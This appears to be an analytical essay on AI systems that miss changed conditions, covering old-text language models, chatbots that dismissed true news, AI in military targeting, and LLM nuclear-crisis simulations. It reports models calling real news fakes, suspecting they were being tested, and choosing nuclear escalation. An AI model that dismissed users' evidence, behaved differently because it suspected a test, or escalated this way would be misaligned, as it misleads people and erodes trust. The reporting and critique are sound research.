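TypewriterLM could answer a question about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. Luo and colleagues traced this to a series of reports on American mineral resources that began in 1882. Library data can give the first year of a series as the date of every volume, so newer volumes can be mistaken for old text. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a congressional journal that started in 1789.

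Classical Chinese books are harder to date because the main collections list no publication years. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, wanted a model trained only on text up to 1840 and first dated many books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. This rule wrongly matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of 502 to 557. The resulting collection mostly ended at 1644 but contained scattered twentieth-century text. Liu rebuilt it and still found some text from after 1840.

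Searching for later dates doesn't solve the problem, because old documents can also mention future dates. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) reports a 1908 loan with repayments scheduled until 1968 among Polish texts published up to 1918.

Some later text also leaked into Talkie's training data, so the model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. In a test of foresight, leaked information like this could be mistaken for a good prediction.

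### Measuring surprise

*Surprisal* measures how improbable a text is under a model. If the model gives the next word a probability of $p$, the word's surprisal is $-\log_2 p$ bits. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Researchers add up the bits for a text and divide by its length in bytes, which in English is roughly the number of letters and spaces.

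Levine and colleagues measured Talkie's surprisal for nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

Luo and colleagues tested several models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025. For 1,744 of these events, they also asked the historical models to explain the event and give its year. The table shows results for the versions that can answer questions.

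| Model | Last year of text | Bits per byte, events before the cutoff | Bits per byte, events after it | Earlier events recalled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 1.32 | 1.87 | 34.5% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.23 | 1.62 | 6.2% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.54 | 2.19 | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2023 | 0.86 | 1.21 | – |

For a 20-letter phrase, Talkie's average surprisal comes to about 26 bits before the cutoff and 37 bits after it. The 11-bit difference means the later phrase is about 2,000 times less probable ($2^{11} = 2{,}048$). Llama, a modern model, showed no such rise in 1913 or 1930. Its surprisal does seem to rise after its own cutoff, but the test had only 38 events from that period.

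The historical models correctly explained fewer than 1 percent of events after their training cutoffs, even under lenient grading. This is weak evidence that no later text leaked into TypewriterLM's training data, because TypewriterLM recalls only 6 percent of events from before its cutoff and could also fail to recall most of what leaked in.

Some of the rise in surprisal comes from new words rather than unexpected events. Kocur put old and new Polish words into matching sentences. For Kocur's largest model, surprisal was about 3.1 bits per byte higher for words from after 1918 than for older words. Modern Polish models didn't show this gap. Talkie would assign a low probability to a sentence about a transistor even if the event it described were routine.

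Another possible reason surprisal levels off is that later texts, however strange the events they describe, are still in English, so the model can still predict much of their spelling and grammar. High surprisal can therefore suggest that a text was written after the model's training data ends, but it does little to show whether the text comes from 1965 or 2005.

Surprisal doesn't mark the cutoff precisely either. Liu tested the Chinese model on imperial annals that historians compiled long after 1840. The ratio of its surprisal to a modern model's was lowest for events of the 1770s and was already rising in the 1790s. The court chronicles that made up most of the late training material ended in 1820, so the record was thin well before 1840. Adding later court records to a smaller model's training reduced the rise from 33 to 16 percent. Surprisal seems to depend on how well the training record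 covers a period. Poor coverage in the training data also makes a situation out of distribution for a driving policy.

### What Talkie predicts and what it can learn

The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* quotes Talkie's answer to whether a second world war was coming. The answer was no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away." It also mentioned "smouldering animosities" and listed China and Japan as a possible flashpoint, and Japan did invade Manchuria in 1931.

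Talkie predicted that steamships would link London and New York in ten days in 2026. Liners were already faster than that in 1930, so the prediction probably comes from the many older texts in its training data. A model with a 1930 cutoff doesn't necessarily reflect the outlook of a well-informed person in 1930.

One optimistic answer can't show how well Talkie forecasts, especially since its training text contained some details of the war it rated unlikely. A forecast is also different from a decision. In October 1973, General Elazar accepted the estimate that war was unlikely but still sent more tanks to the Golan. Nobody has shown what precautions Talkie would recommend or take.

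Levine and colleagues also tested whether models with no knowledge of digital computers could learn the programming language Python from examples. They put a few Python functions into the prompt, asked for a new one, and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The historical models did far worse than modern ones but improved slowly with size. Every correct solution was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best-known case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions, but it could also be a lucky edit, since the model had many attempts.

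To measure how much the old text limited Talkie's performance, its developers trained a second model on modern web text, with the same design and computing power. Talkie did about as well as the modern model on basic language and number tasks, but worse on average and clearly worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Talkie's text has more scanning errors, and the developers caution on their code page, talkie-lm, that the subject matter also differs.

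A change in style alone can make a familiar task harder for a model. Luo and colleagues rewrote questions about everyday activities, such as cooking and fishing, in the prose of the 1800s, aiming to keep them equally difficult. For example, "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36 to 40 percent, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66 to 54 percent.

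These historical models are small, and there is far less old text than modern text to train them on. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found that Talkie's probabilities fitted authentic period answers better than those of the other models it scored in this way. But on knowledge questions in another part of the test, Talkie scored 23 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, a large modern model, scored 98. Talkie's failures may therefore come from its size as much as from its cutoff.

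### Yearly models in financial forecasting

Economists use models trained only on old text to avoid *lookahead bias*. If a modern model predicts a company's share price from a 2010 news story, it may reproduce the actual outcome from its training data. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using a separate model for each year from 1999 to 2024.

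To check whether text from after each model's cutoff had leaked into its training data, the researchers gave the model a list of three successive presidents and asked for the next one. Across all models, 67 of 83 answers were right when the election came before the cutoff, and none of 73 were right when it came after. The 2005 model answered "George W." for the elections of 2008, 2016, 2020 and 2024. From 2016 on, the prompt listed Barack Obama as a later president, so the model repeated the name despite evidence that Bush had left office.

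He and colleagues then used the yearly models to choose shares based on news stories. The return relative to risk was 54 percent of what a larger modern model achieved. At least that much of the modern model's success didn't depend on training on text written after the stories. The other 46 percent could come from that later text, from the modern model's greater ability, or from both.

A model without hindsight can also look better informed than it is. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models only a date and asked whether the American economy had grown by more than 2 percent in that quarter. They measured how often a model scored a quarter of strong growth above a quarter of weak growth, which random guessing would do 50 percent of the time. Models whose training text mostly couldn't have contained the answers did so up to 64 percent of the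 time, because their general associations with dates and eras happened to match the outcomes. Most of the modern models did better than the yearly models, which suggests that the modern models had memorized the outcomes.

### Why surprisal doesn't make a model cautious

A French officer who read a report of tanks in the Ardennes in May 1940 might have found it improbable, then concluded that the army's picture of the enemy was out of date, and then asked for reserves. These steps require three separate abilities, and having one doesn't guarantee having the next.

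Researchers calculate Talkie's surprisal, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, from outside the model, using the probabilities it assigns. Nothing in Talkie's basic training makes it stop or ask for help when surprisal is high, and the same is true of a cloned driving policy.

The second ability requires some representation of the present date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured this by asking models for the current year and by having them continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". A model that continues with "was" treats 1960 as past, and one that continues with "will" treats it as future. For 13 models without chat training, the year at which the verb switched from "was" to "will" was on average within ten months of the end of the training data.

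The researchers then put a different date in the instructions at the start of the prompt. Across 351 target years, the model gave the target year 94.6 percent of the time when asked, but its verbs implied that year only 1.7 percent of the time. Further training on text with altered years shifted the year implied by the verbs to the target in only one of eight models. A model can therefore give today's date correctly and still write as if it were an earlier year.

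### Chatbots that rejected true news

Deployed chatbots have shown the same problem with real events. In April 2025, a user of Google's Gemini 2.5 noticed that the model, in its written reasoning, attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty computer clock. The user reports in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* that when they pointed this out, the model apologized, then described April 3, 2025 as about a year away.

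*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes another case of a model not accepting the date it was given. Gemini 3 was editing a newsletter about recent events in AI, and its instructions gave the date as November 18, 2025. In its reasoning, it treated that date as the future and the newsletter as fiction.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed Gemini 3 news articles, images and search results to prove that it was November 2025. The model replied that they were AI-generated fakes and listed supposed giveaways, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*. Karpathy then realized that the model's search tool was off, and the model accepted the date once the tool was on.

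On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports how several chatbots replied when reporters asked about it within hours of the capture. ChatGPT flatly denied that it had happened, treating its lack of information as evidence that the user was wrong. Claude first answered that it had no such information as of its January 2025 cutoff, but treated that as a reason to check, found ten news sources and corrected itself.

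CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days later because it searched the web this time. Its maker probably hadn't retrained it in that time, so old training data can't fully explain the first answer. ChatGPT had also failed to search. Chatbots don't search for every question because searching is slow and uses more computing power. Automated systems decide when to search. The AI search service Perplexity also denied the capture. A spokesperson said its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and given it fewer resources.

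Search can correct a model's answer without correcting its reasoning. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user describes asking Gemini 3 about current events in February 2026, with search on and the date in its instructions. In its reasoning, the model called real news reports satire or simulations and suggested that it was being tested. Its final answers were still nearly always reasonable because it answered as though the supposed simulation were real, so it had the third ability without the second.

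These are individual reports about particular versions, so they can't show how often such errors occur. The chatbots had also been trained further, including with reinforcement learning, so copying old text may be only part of the cause. Some skepticism is useful, since people do send chatbots fake news and false dates. Israeli intelligence officers had a similar reason for doubt in October 1973, after the false alarm in May, but unlike a chatbot with web search, they had no quick way to check.

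## Language models in military planning and crisis simulations

Armies now use AI to sort intelligence, suggest targets and draft plans, so the same headquarters rely on both doctrine and learned policies. V. Srivatsan, a retired Indian naval commander, argues that the two reinforce each other's mistakes, and that this happened to the United States and Israel in the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026. The records that could settle whether he is right are secret. Language models are easier to study in simulated crises, where some have turned to nuclear weapons far more readily than any government has since 1945.

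### How software could harden doctrine

Srivatsan (2026), in *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*, describes a loop with five stages:

1. *Doctrine input.* Planners build assumptions into a system, for example that an enemy will behave as it did before. The system treats them as fixed.
2. *AI training.* Developers train the system on historical data that reflect the same assumptions, so its output seems to confirm what the army already believed.
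3. *Filtered output.* The system does generate unlikely but serious scenarios, but it gives them low confidence scores. They end up in an annex or drop out of the briefing.
4. *Reinforcement.* Commanders who are short of time accept outputs that agree with doctrine, because only a departure from doctrine needs a justification. Each acceptance strengthens the original assumption.
5. *Attention-gating failure.* The software ranks outputs by confidence, relevance and fit with what the user wants. The unexpected scenario stays in the system but never reaches the person who decides.

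Srivatsan thinks sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, makes all of this worse.

Ranking threats by probability alone could hide the more dangerous one. Suppose the software gives a border raid a 30 percent chance and a naval blockade a 2 percent chance, and the briefing omits anything below 5 percent, so the commander hears only about the raid. If the raid would do 3 units of damage and the blockade 100, the expected damage is 0.9 for the raid and 2 for the blockade. Ranking by probability times damage would fix this without a better forecast, unless the software had greatly underestimated the chance of a blockade because the enemy had never tried one.

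Commanders dismissed unwelcome scenarios long before AI, as Gamelin did with the 1938 map exercise about the Ardennes. Srivatsan hypothesizes that software makes this faster and makes an old assumption seem more authoritative by presenting it as a calculated score. Testing this would require evidence from real systems.

### Evidence from the Iran war

Srivatsan offers four cases from the war.

| Case | What is documented | What Srivatsan infers |
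|---|---|---|
| School in Minab | An American strike hit a school that intelligence data still listed as a military site | AI matched patterns in outdated data |
| Pace of targeting | AI suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day | Reviewers approved targets without really judging them |
| Strait of Hormuz | Iran in effect closed the strait, a main route for Gulf oil and gas, and attacked energy sites | AI rated this unlikely because Iran had relied on proxy forces from 2015 to 2024 |
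| War plans | The same Iranian attacks | AI generated such scenarios, marked them "low confidence" and put them in annexes |

Nobody outside the military has seen the outputs that the last column describes. Srivatsan's endnotes cite press reports, commentary and general research on automation and sycophancy, but no briefing, annex or confidence score from the war. The third and fifth stages, which matter most to the argument, therefore have no direct support.

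The surprise over Hormuz also has explanations that don't involve AI. Leaders may have dismissed the danger themselves, or seen it and accepted it. Iran had threatened for years to close the strait, so the news in a language model's training data would have mentioned a closure many times, even though Iran had never carried out the threat.

The evidence on the pace of targeting is better but still incomplete. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software with Anthropic's Claude model embedded in it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Srivatsan gives a rate of 42 targets an hour, which is about 1,000 targets over 24 hours. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because one reviewer would have had 86 seconds per target, while 40 reviewers sharing the work would have had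 almost an hour. According to Particle News' *Pentagon probes AI role after US strike on Iranian school*, Admiral Brad Cooper said that humans approved the strikes.

### Who or what failed in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults.

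The building had once belonged to an Iranian naval base. The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence was built between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016, and that satellite images showed public entrances, painted play areas and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled the building a military target when it passed its data to Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that didn't connect to the main military database.

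Accounts differ on why nobody caught the error:

- **Human reviewers lacked current information.** Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people, not AI. Reviewers who saw only the old data had little reason to doubt the target unless somebody compared old and new satellite images.
- **Officials ignored alerts.** The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources described alerts, built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, to recheck old intelligence. Officials ignored them for "expediency".
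- **Staff relied too much on Maven.** Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report based on American coverage, adds that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is responsible neither for the underlying data nor for finding flaws in it.

These accounts are mostly compatible. The database was wrong, the software passed the error on, and people approved the strike. It is harder to reconcile the claim that staff ignored alerts with the claim that they expected an alert that never came, though the two may concern different programs. Egypt Independent reports that Central Command received the investigation's findings in April. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) described congressional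 pressure to publish them, but they were still unpublished in late October, and AI's role remained unresolved.

The Minab case supports Srivatsan's concern about people trusting software too much, but it is weak evidence for a loop between doctrine and training, because a wrong label can mislead any reader, with or without AI. The label would have been corrected if the 2019 note had reached the right database, whereas retraining Maven would not have fixed it.

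### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modeled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 options: 8 concessions, a return to pre-crisis positions, 11 forms of diplomatic, economic or conventional pressure, and 10 nuclear actions. The models received descriptions of these options but not the values Payne used for scoring, which ran from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

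The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level. Tactical strikes hit military targets, while strategic ones threaten an enemy's cities.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least nuclear signaling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| At least tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| At least a strategic nuclear threat | 64% | 29% | 36% |
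| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical use in 20 of 21 games, or 95 percent, a figure that made headlines. This level covers every action Payne scored at or above a tactical strike, including two that only threaten cities. Models made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If no nuclear strike followed in those games, as few as 17 of the 21 games, or 81 percent, involved actual nuclear use.

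A rate per game also looks much higher than a rate per decision. The models chose about 650 actions. Payne counts 28 at or above the tactical level that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also chosen such an action in the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or 11 percent of actions.

No model made a concession, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which happened 45 times. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

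Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2. Without a deadline, it reached the tactical level 17 percent of the time and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six of eight games. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one.

### Objections to the design

The rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. A side that made a concession therefore usually lost territory. Fighting also reduced each side's forces, but civilian deaths didn't affect who won.

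Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation. One scenario included a warning that the player would lose its allies if it backed down. Another described an imminent attack and stated that success "requires decisive nuclear action". A model that chose a nuclear strike in the second scenario may simply have been following its instructions.

The deadline games also used different scenarios from the other games, including the imminent attack and a threat to overthrow the government. They therefore combined time pressure with higher stakes, and Payne acknowledges that the tournament can't fully separate their effects. In earlier rounds, GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in the imminent-attack scenario when nobody enforced the deadline, which suggests that the deadline itself mattered. Running every scenario with and without a deadline would test this better.

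*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticizes another rule, which represented accidents by giving each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars resulted from this rule, after the model had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war, which it did once.

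### Human experts and newer models

Payne had no human players for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, and by Payne's account the models were significantly more aggressive. But that game had no nuclear options, so it can't show what experts would have done in Payne's. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) found that all five models they tested escalated, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons.

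Nobody seems to have repeated Payne's tournament with later models. The closest comparison is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), which tested GPT-5.2 again, newer versions of Claude and Gemini, and five other models. Each model answered single questions based on 76 crisis scenarios, choosing either not to escalate or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Each model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

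These results are closer to Payne's than they look. A model with an independent 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 33 percent of 20-turn games. Jensen and colleagues' questions also involved no opponent who responded and no territory to win.

When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The answers also varied with the country the model was advising. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear threats and strikes was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States.

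In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) found a similar effect in an informal test of a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery to save 1,000 of its own civilians, which would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. It chose to destroy the battery in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't show this pattern.

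Other simulations have produced more restraint. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers and let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The models avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson also told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. In the simulations behind RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, nuclear use usually stayed limited, and most crises ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining.

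### What were the models copying?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. A policy trained to copy leaders' decisions in the crises since then would almost never use one, so Payne's models were not copying those decisions.

But the models learned from text, and much of the text about nuclear crises doesn't record decisions. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy analyze threats and resolve, while few authors write about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on enemies believing them. They express their doubts in private meetings, little of which ends up in training data. A model that copies this record could threaten often but rarely strike, the pattern Jensen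 and colleagues found.

In a follow-up check, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. So the models draw on published doctrine, and some of the differences between their answers for different countries may reflect real differences in policy.

Training text can't fully explain why models go to war, because League and Dawson's models avoided war until they received a new objective. This suggests that the game's incentives matter, although the text may still shape what a model does once it has an objective. League and Dawson can't say whether the missing objective or the freedom to write their own moves made their models less aggressive than Payne's. They propose testing this with a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, varying each factor separately.

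Payne suggests that later training also matters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward models for answers that human raters prefer, and this may have taught GPT-5.2 a restraint that fails under enough pressure. Even while ordering tactical strikes, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was avoiding population centers. Payne's argument is nearly the opposite of how Panda and Reddie describe it, as a hypothesis about training that causes escalation. OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its training for Payne to check the explanation. Playing the same game with a model before and after this training would be a more direct test.

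Incentives are the best-supported explanation so far, because changing the objective changed the behavior, but a few runs are not enough to rule out the other explanations.

League and Dawson saw much clearer copying in a set of Napoleonic wargames. The model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game, much like the robot arm that reached for a bottle after somebody had removed it. Historical records include Napoleon's famous decision to invade, but no nuclear war between two superpowers that a model could copy.

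Srivatsan predicts a different error, in which an AI trained on 25 years of nuclear restraint would put the chance of a tactical nuclear strike below 1 percent if Pakistan faced defeat by India. Payne's models didn't show such restraint in their own choices, but they made a similar mistake when forecasting an opponent's choices. GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it carried out. In the next-to-last turn before one deadline, Gemini cited this pattern and expected a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose nuclear strikes. In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's "crying wolf" might hide a real attack, then predicted only a threat. Israeli intelligence misjudged an opponent in a similar way in October 1973.

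### Planning aids that argue back

Planning aids can also help a staff consider more possibilities. In *COA-GPT* (2024), Goecks and Waytowich of the US Army's research laboratory describe a language model that receives military doctrine in its prompt and drafts courses of action within seconds. The commander can object and get a revised plan. They tested it in a military version of the video game StarCraft II, which is very different from a real headquarters. Because the doctrine is in the prompt, a staff can rewrite it, or ask for a plan that assumes the doctrine is wrong, without retraining the model.

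Panda and Reddie doubt that games between AI models reveal much about how people would act, but they see a large role for AI in games where human players still make the decisions. AI could write scenarios, prepare answers to players' questions, suggest how an enemy might respond and search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when players' stated reasons didn't match their decisions.

Srivatsan wants armies to change how they use AI, not to use less of it. In the proposed "Dissent Mode", staff would tell a system to argue against the commander's preferred plan. The commander would also have to state in advance which observations would show that the plan's assumptions were wrong. An officer with the authority to bypass the normal chain of command would certify that somebody had considered the dissenting scenarios. Wargames would feed the software contradictory data, and planners would earn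 credit for finding its blind spots.

The officer may matter more than the dissenting software. By Srivatsan's own account, existing systems can already generate surprising scenarios, but it is difficult to get anyone to read them. More scenarios could make this harder, since Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI may overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. A statement of what would disprove the plan is short, and a commander who wrote it can't easily claim later that the evidence was ambiguous.

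Srivatsan also proposes running two independent systems with different assumptions and bringing in a person when they disagree about a high-risk strike. This would work poorly with models like those that Jensen and colleagues tested, which often gave different answers when asked the same question again. Staff would have to run each system many times to tell a real difference between them from chance. Agreement could also be misleading because, as Srivatsan notes, two systems trained on the same assumptions may agree only for that reason.

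Srivatsan reports no trial of these remedies but proposes a six-month pilot in one Indian joint command. A useful pilot would compare staffs with and without the dissenting software in exercises where the enemy departs from its past behavior, and measure how soon each staff changed its plan. Based on Finkel's work on surprise, the pilot could also score how well each staff recovered from an attack that neither it nor the software had predicted.

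## Which signs of new conditions were missed, and why

In all seven cases, somebody or something had evidence that conditions had changed.

| Case | Sign of new conditions | Who or what had it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| French army, 1940 | Clues pointing to an attack through the Ardennes | Intelligence officers and a military attaché | Nobody combined them into an estimate of German plans |
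| Israeli army, 1973 | Egyptian and Syrian troops in attack positions, Soviet families leaving | Military Intelligence and senior commanders | Analysts took the troops for maneuvers or a limited reprisal |
| Driverless taxis, 2025 | Dark traffic lights across San Francisco | The cars | Too many cars asked for help at once |
| Robot arms | An empty spot where the bottle usually stood | The camera image | The policy made its usual movement anyway |
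| Sepsis alerts, 2020 | More alerts from fewer patients | Nurses and the alert records | The hospital reacted only after nurses complained |
| Language models trained on old text | Later events were improbable under the model | Researchers, who calculated this from outside | Nothing in training made the model more cautious |
| Language models in simulated crises | An opponent's empty threats might hide a real attack | Gemini 3 Flash, in its own written assessment | It still predicted only another threat |

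A warning can fail because nobody collects it, somebody mistakes it for something familiar, it never reaches the person who decides, or no response is ready when it arrives. An AI model, or the system around it, can fail in the same ways.

The robot that pushed a recycling bin could not sense the weight inside. French intelligence could choose what to collect, but it mostly counted German divisions. A model can check for new conditions only if engineers give it a way to do so, and even then it may not check, as when ChatGPT denied the capture of Maduro without searching the web.

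Egypt held maneuvers every year, so the easiest explanation for troops at the canal was another exercise. Chatbots similarly mistook new events for something familiar when they dismissed real news as satire or fake. A cloned policy can make this mistake without considering any explanation, because it was trained only on responses to old situations.

The 2019 note about the Minab school never reached the main target database. Information can also fail to spread inside a single model, even though it has no separate offices. For example, the language models in Van Adrichem and colleagues' study could state the year they were given but did not use it when choosing verbs.

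On October 6, 1973, Israeli leaders believed the final warning, but their plans required 48 hours' notice and they had less than ten. A cloned policy also needs a prepared response to new conditions, because without one even a perfect detector would not help. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes a robot arm that pauses when its behavior departs from normal, then tries a small change of position, then returns to a state from which it is likely to succeed. These responses raised success rates even when people deliberately interfered.

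### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

These failures are much easier to sort afterward than to avoid at the time. The best-known study of this problem concerns Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on December 7, 1941. American intelligence officers had predicted a Japanese attack on November 30 or December 7, but they expected it in Southeast Asia, Guam or the Philippines.

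In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) showed that several government agencies each held pieces of the evidence. Bureaucracy delayed some pieces and secrecy rules held back others. Still others were hard to pick out from what Wohlstetter called noise, which included signs that Japan would advance south or attack Siberia. These looked just as important as the signals pointing to Hawaii until the attack made the difference obvious. In 1940, the Allies likewise had to weigh clues about the Ardennes against captured German plans that pointed to Belgium.

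More evidence might not have prevented the surprise at Pearl Harbor. The CIA's *Pearl Harbor Estimating* largely blames a "faulty stereotype" of Japan. The foreword to Wohlstetter's book warns of "a poverty of expectations", in which people watch for a few familiar dangers instead of the likely ones.

Expectations also determine whether anyone notices that something is missing. According to *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information. But silence is informative only to someone who expected radio traffic, just as a bottle's absence from a table is informative only to a system that tracks where the bottle should be.

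An analyst who warns more readily will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. Israel's false alarm in May 1973 made the October warnings easier to dismiss. A correct warning can also look false if the country mobilizes and its enemy therefore calls off the attack, just as a sepsis alert can look false when early treatment prevents sepsis.

Machines that detect novelty face the same trade-off, but engineers can measure it by running them hundreds of times.

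### Why a cloned policy's own confidence misleads

The simplest way to detect novelty would be to check how confident the policy is in its action. Many policies that control continuous movements output a best guess $m$ and a spread $\sigma$, and a wide spread should mean that the policy is uncertain. For each recorded action $a$ in situation $s$, training minimizes

$$\ln \sigma(s) + \frac{(a - m(s))^2}{2\,\sigma(s)^2}.$$

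The first term favors a narrow spread, and the second keeps it from becoming narrower than the demonstrator's real variation. But training applies both terms only to recorded situations, so nothing stops the spread from shrinking to almost zero in other situations.

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy trained on demonstrations of a simulated robot hand opening a door. The spread of the policy's actions was small near the demonstrations and nearly zero away from them, so it was most confident where it had the least evidence. More training made this worse. A Gaussian process, which bases each prediction on how similar the new situation is to the recorded ones, instead became less certain away from the demonstrations.

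False confidence can also spoil later reinforcement learning that penalizes a policy for straying from the cloned one. If both policies have the same spread $\sigma$ and their average actions differ by $d$, the KL divergence is $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$. A difference of 1 degree gives 2 nats if the spread is half a degree, but 200 nats if it is a twentieth of a degree. The penalty then keeps the new policy closest to the cloned one in situations the demonstrators never met. Cohen and colleagues described the opposite problem, in which a model of human behavior allows too many different actions in unfamiliar situations.

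### Distance from the training data

A detector can instead measure how far a situation lies from the recorded ones. The *Mahalanobis distance* does this while taking into account how measurements vary together:

$$d_M = \sqrt{(x - \bar{x})^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \bar{x})}.$$

Here $x$ is the new situation, $\bar{x}$ is the average of the recorded ones, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each measurement varies and how strongly the measurements vary together.

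Suppose that in a car's recordings the average speed is 50 km/h, with a standard deviation of 10, and the average gap to the car ahead is 30 meters, with a standard deviation of 6. Drivers leave more room when they go faster, so speed and gap have a correlation of 0.8. At 60 km/h, the Mahalanobis distance is 1.1 with a gap of 36 meters and 3.2 with a gap of 24 meters. The second distance is larger because the drivers rarely went fast and followed closely at the same time. Checking speed and gap separately would miss this difference, since each is one standard deviation from its average in both situations.

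In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues (2025) calculated this distance for a robot that scooped rice from one bowl into another. They described each moment with 1,056 numbers computed from the camera images and the robot's pose. In one trial, a policy trained on 20 demonstrations moved the spoon outside the target bowl and got stuck, and the distance peaked at about 160. With a better policy, the distance stayed below 100 throughout the trial.

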